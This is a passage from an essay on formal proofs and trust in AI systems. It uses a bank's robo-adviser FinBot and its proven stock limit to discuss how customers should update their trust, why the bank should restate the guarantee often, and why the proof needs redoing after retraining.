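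The objection to fixed proofs does not depend on this remedy, but there is a good reply to it. Trust can change sensibly even when the proof stays the same. The customer's confidence in the risk limit should stay high for as long as the proof applies, while her opinion of the adviser's returns should change with the results. Knowing which property is fixed can help her interpret a bad year. If her investments fall by 10 per cent and her statement shows 40 per cent in stocks, she can see that the adviser stayed within the limit and that the loss has some other cause. Similarly, the *LeanSide* students grew more confident in the system while its verdict on a proof stayed the same.

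This reply works only if the bank keeps reminding customers what it proved. FinBot's customers read about the proof only once, and reading about it did not visibly protect their trust after a loss. The bank could print the share of stocks beside the limit on each monthly statement, so that customers would see the guarantee being met as often as they saw their balance. Salehi Fathabadi similarly suggests that engineers monitor learned systems while they run and tell people what they have proved and under which assumptions.

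The objection is stronger when the bank retrains the adviser, because customers may go on trusting a limit that the old proof no longer covers. The bank would have to prove that the limit still holds before each release, or tell customers that the guarantee had lapsed.

Salehi Fathabadi also wants the people affected by a system to help choose what engineers verify, through workshops and discussion of draft specifications in plain language. A bank could do this with a few dozen customers before paying for a proof. The customers might ask for a limit on losses rather than on stocks, but the bank could not prove that losses would stay within a limit without strong assumptions about the market.
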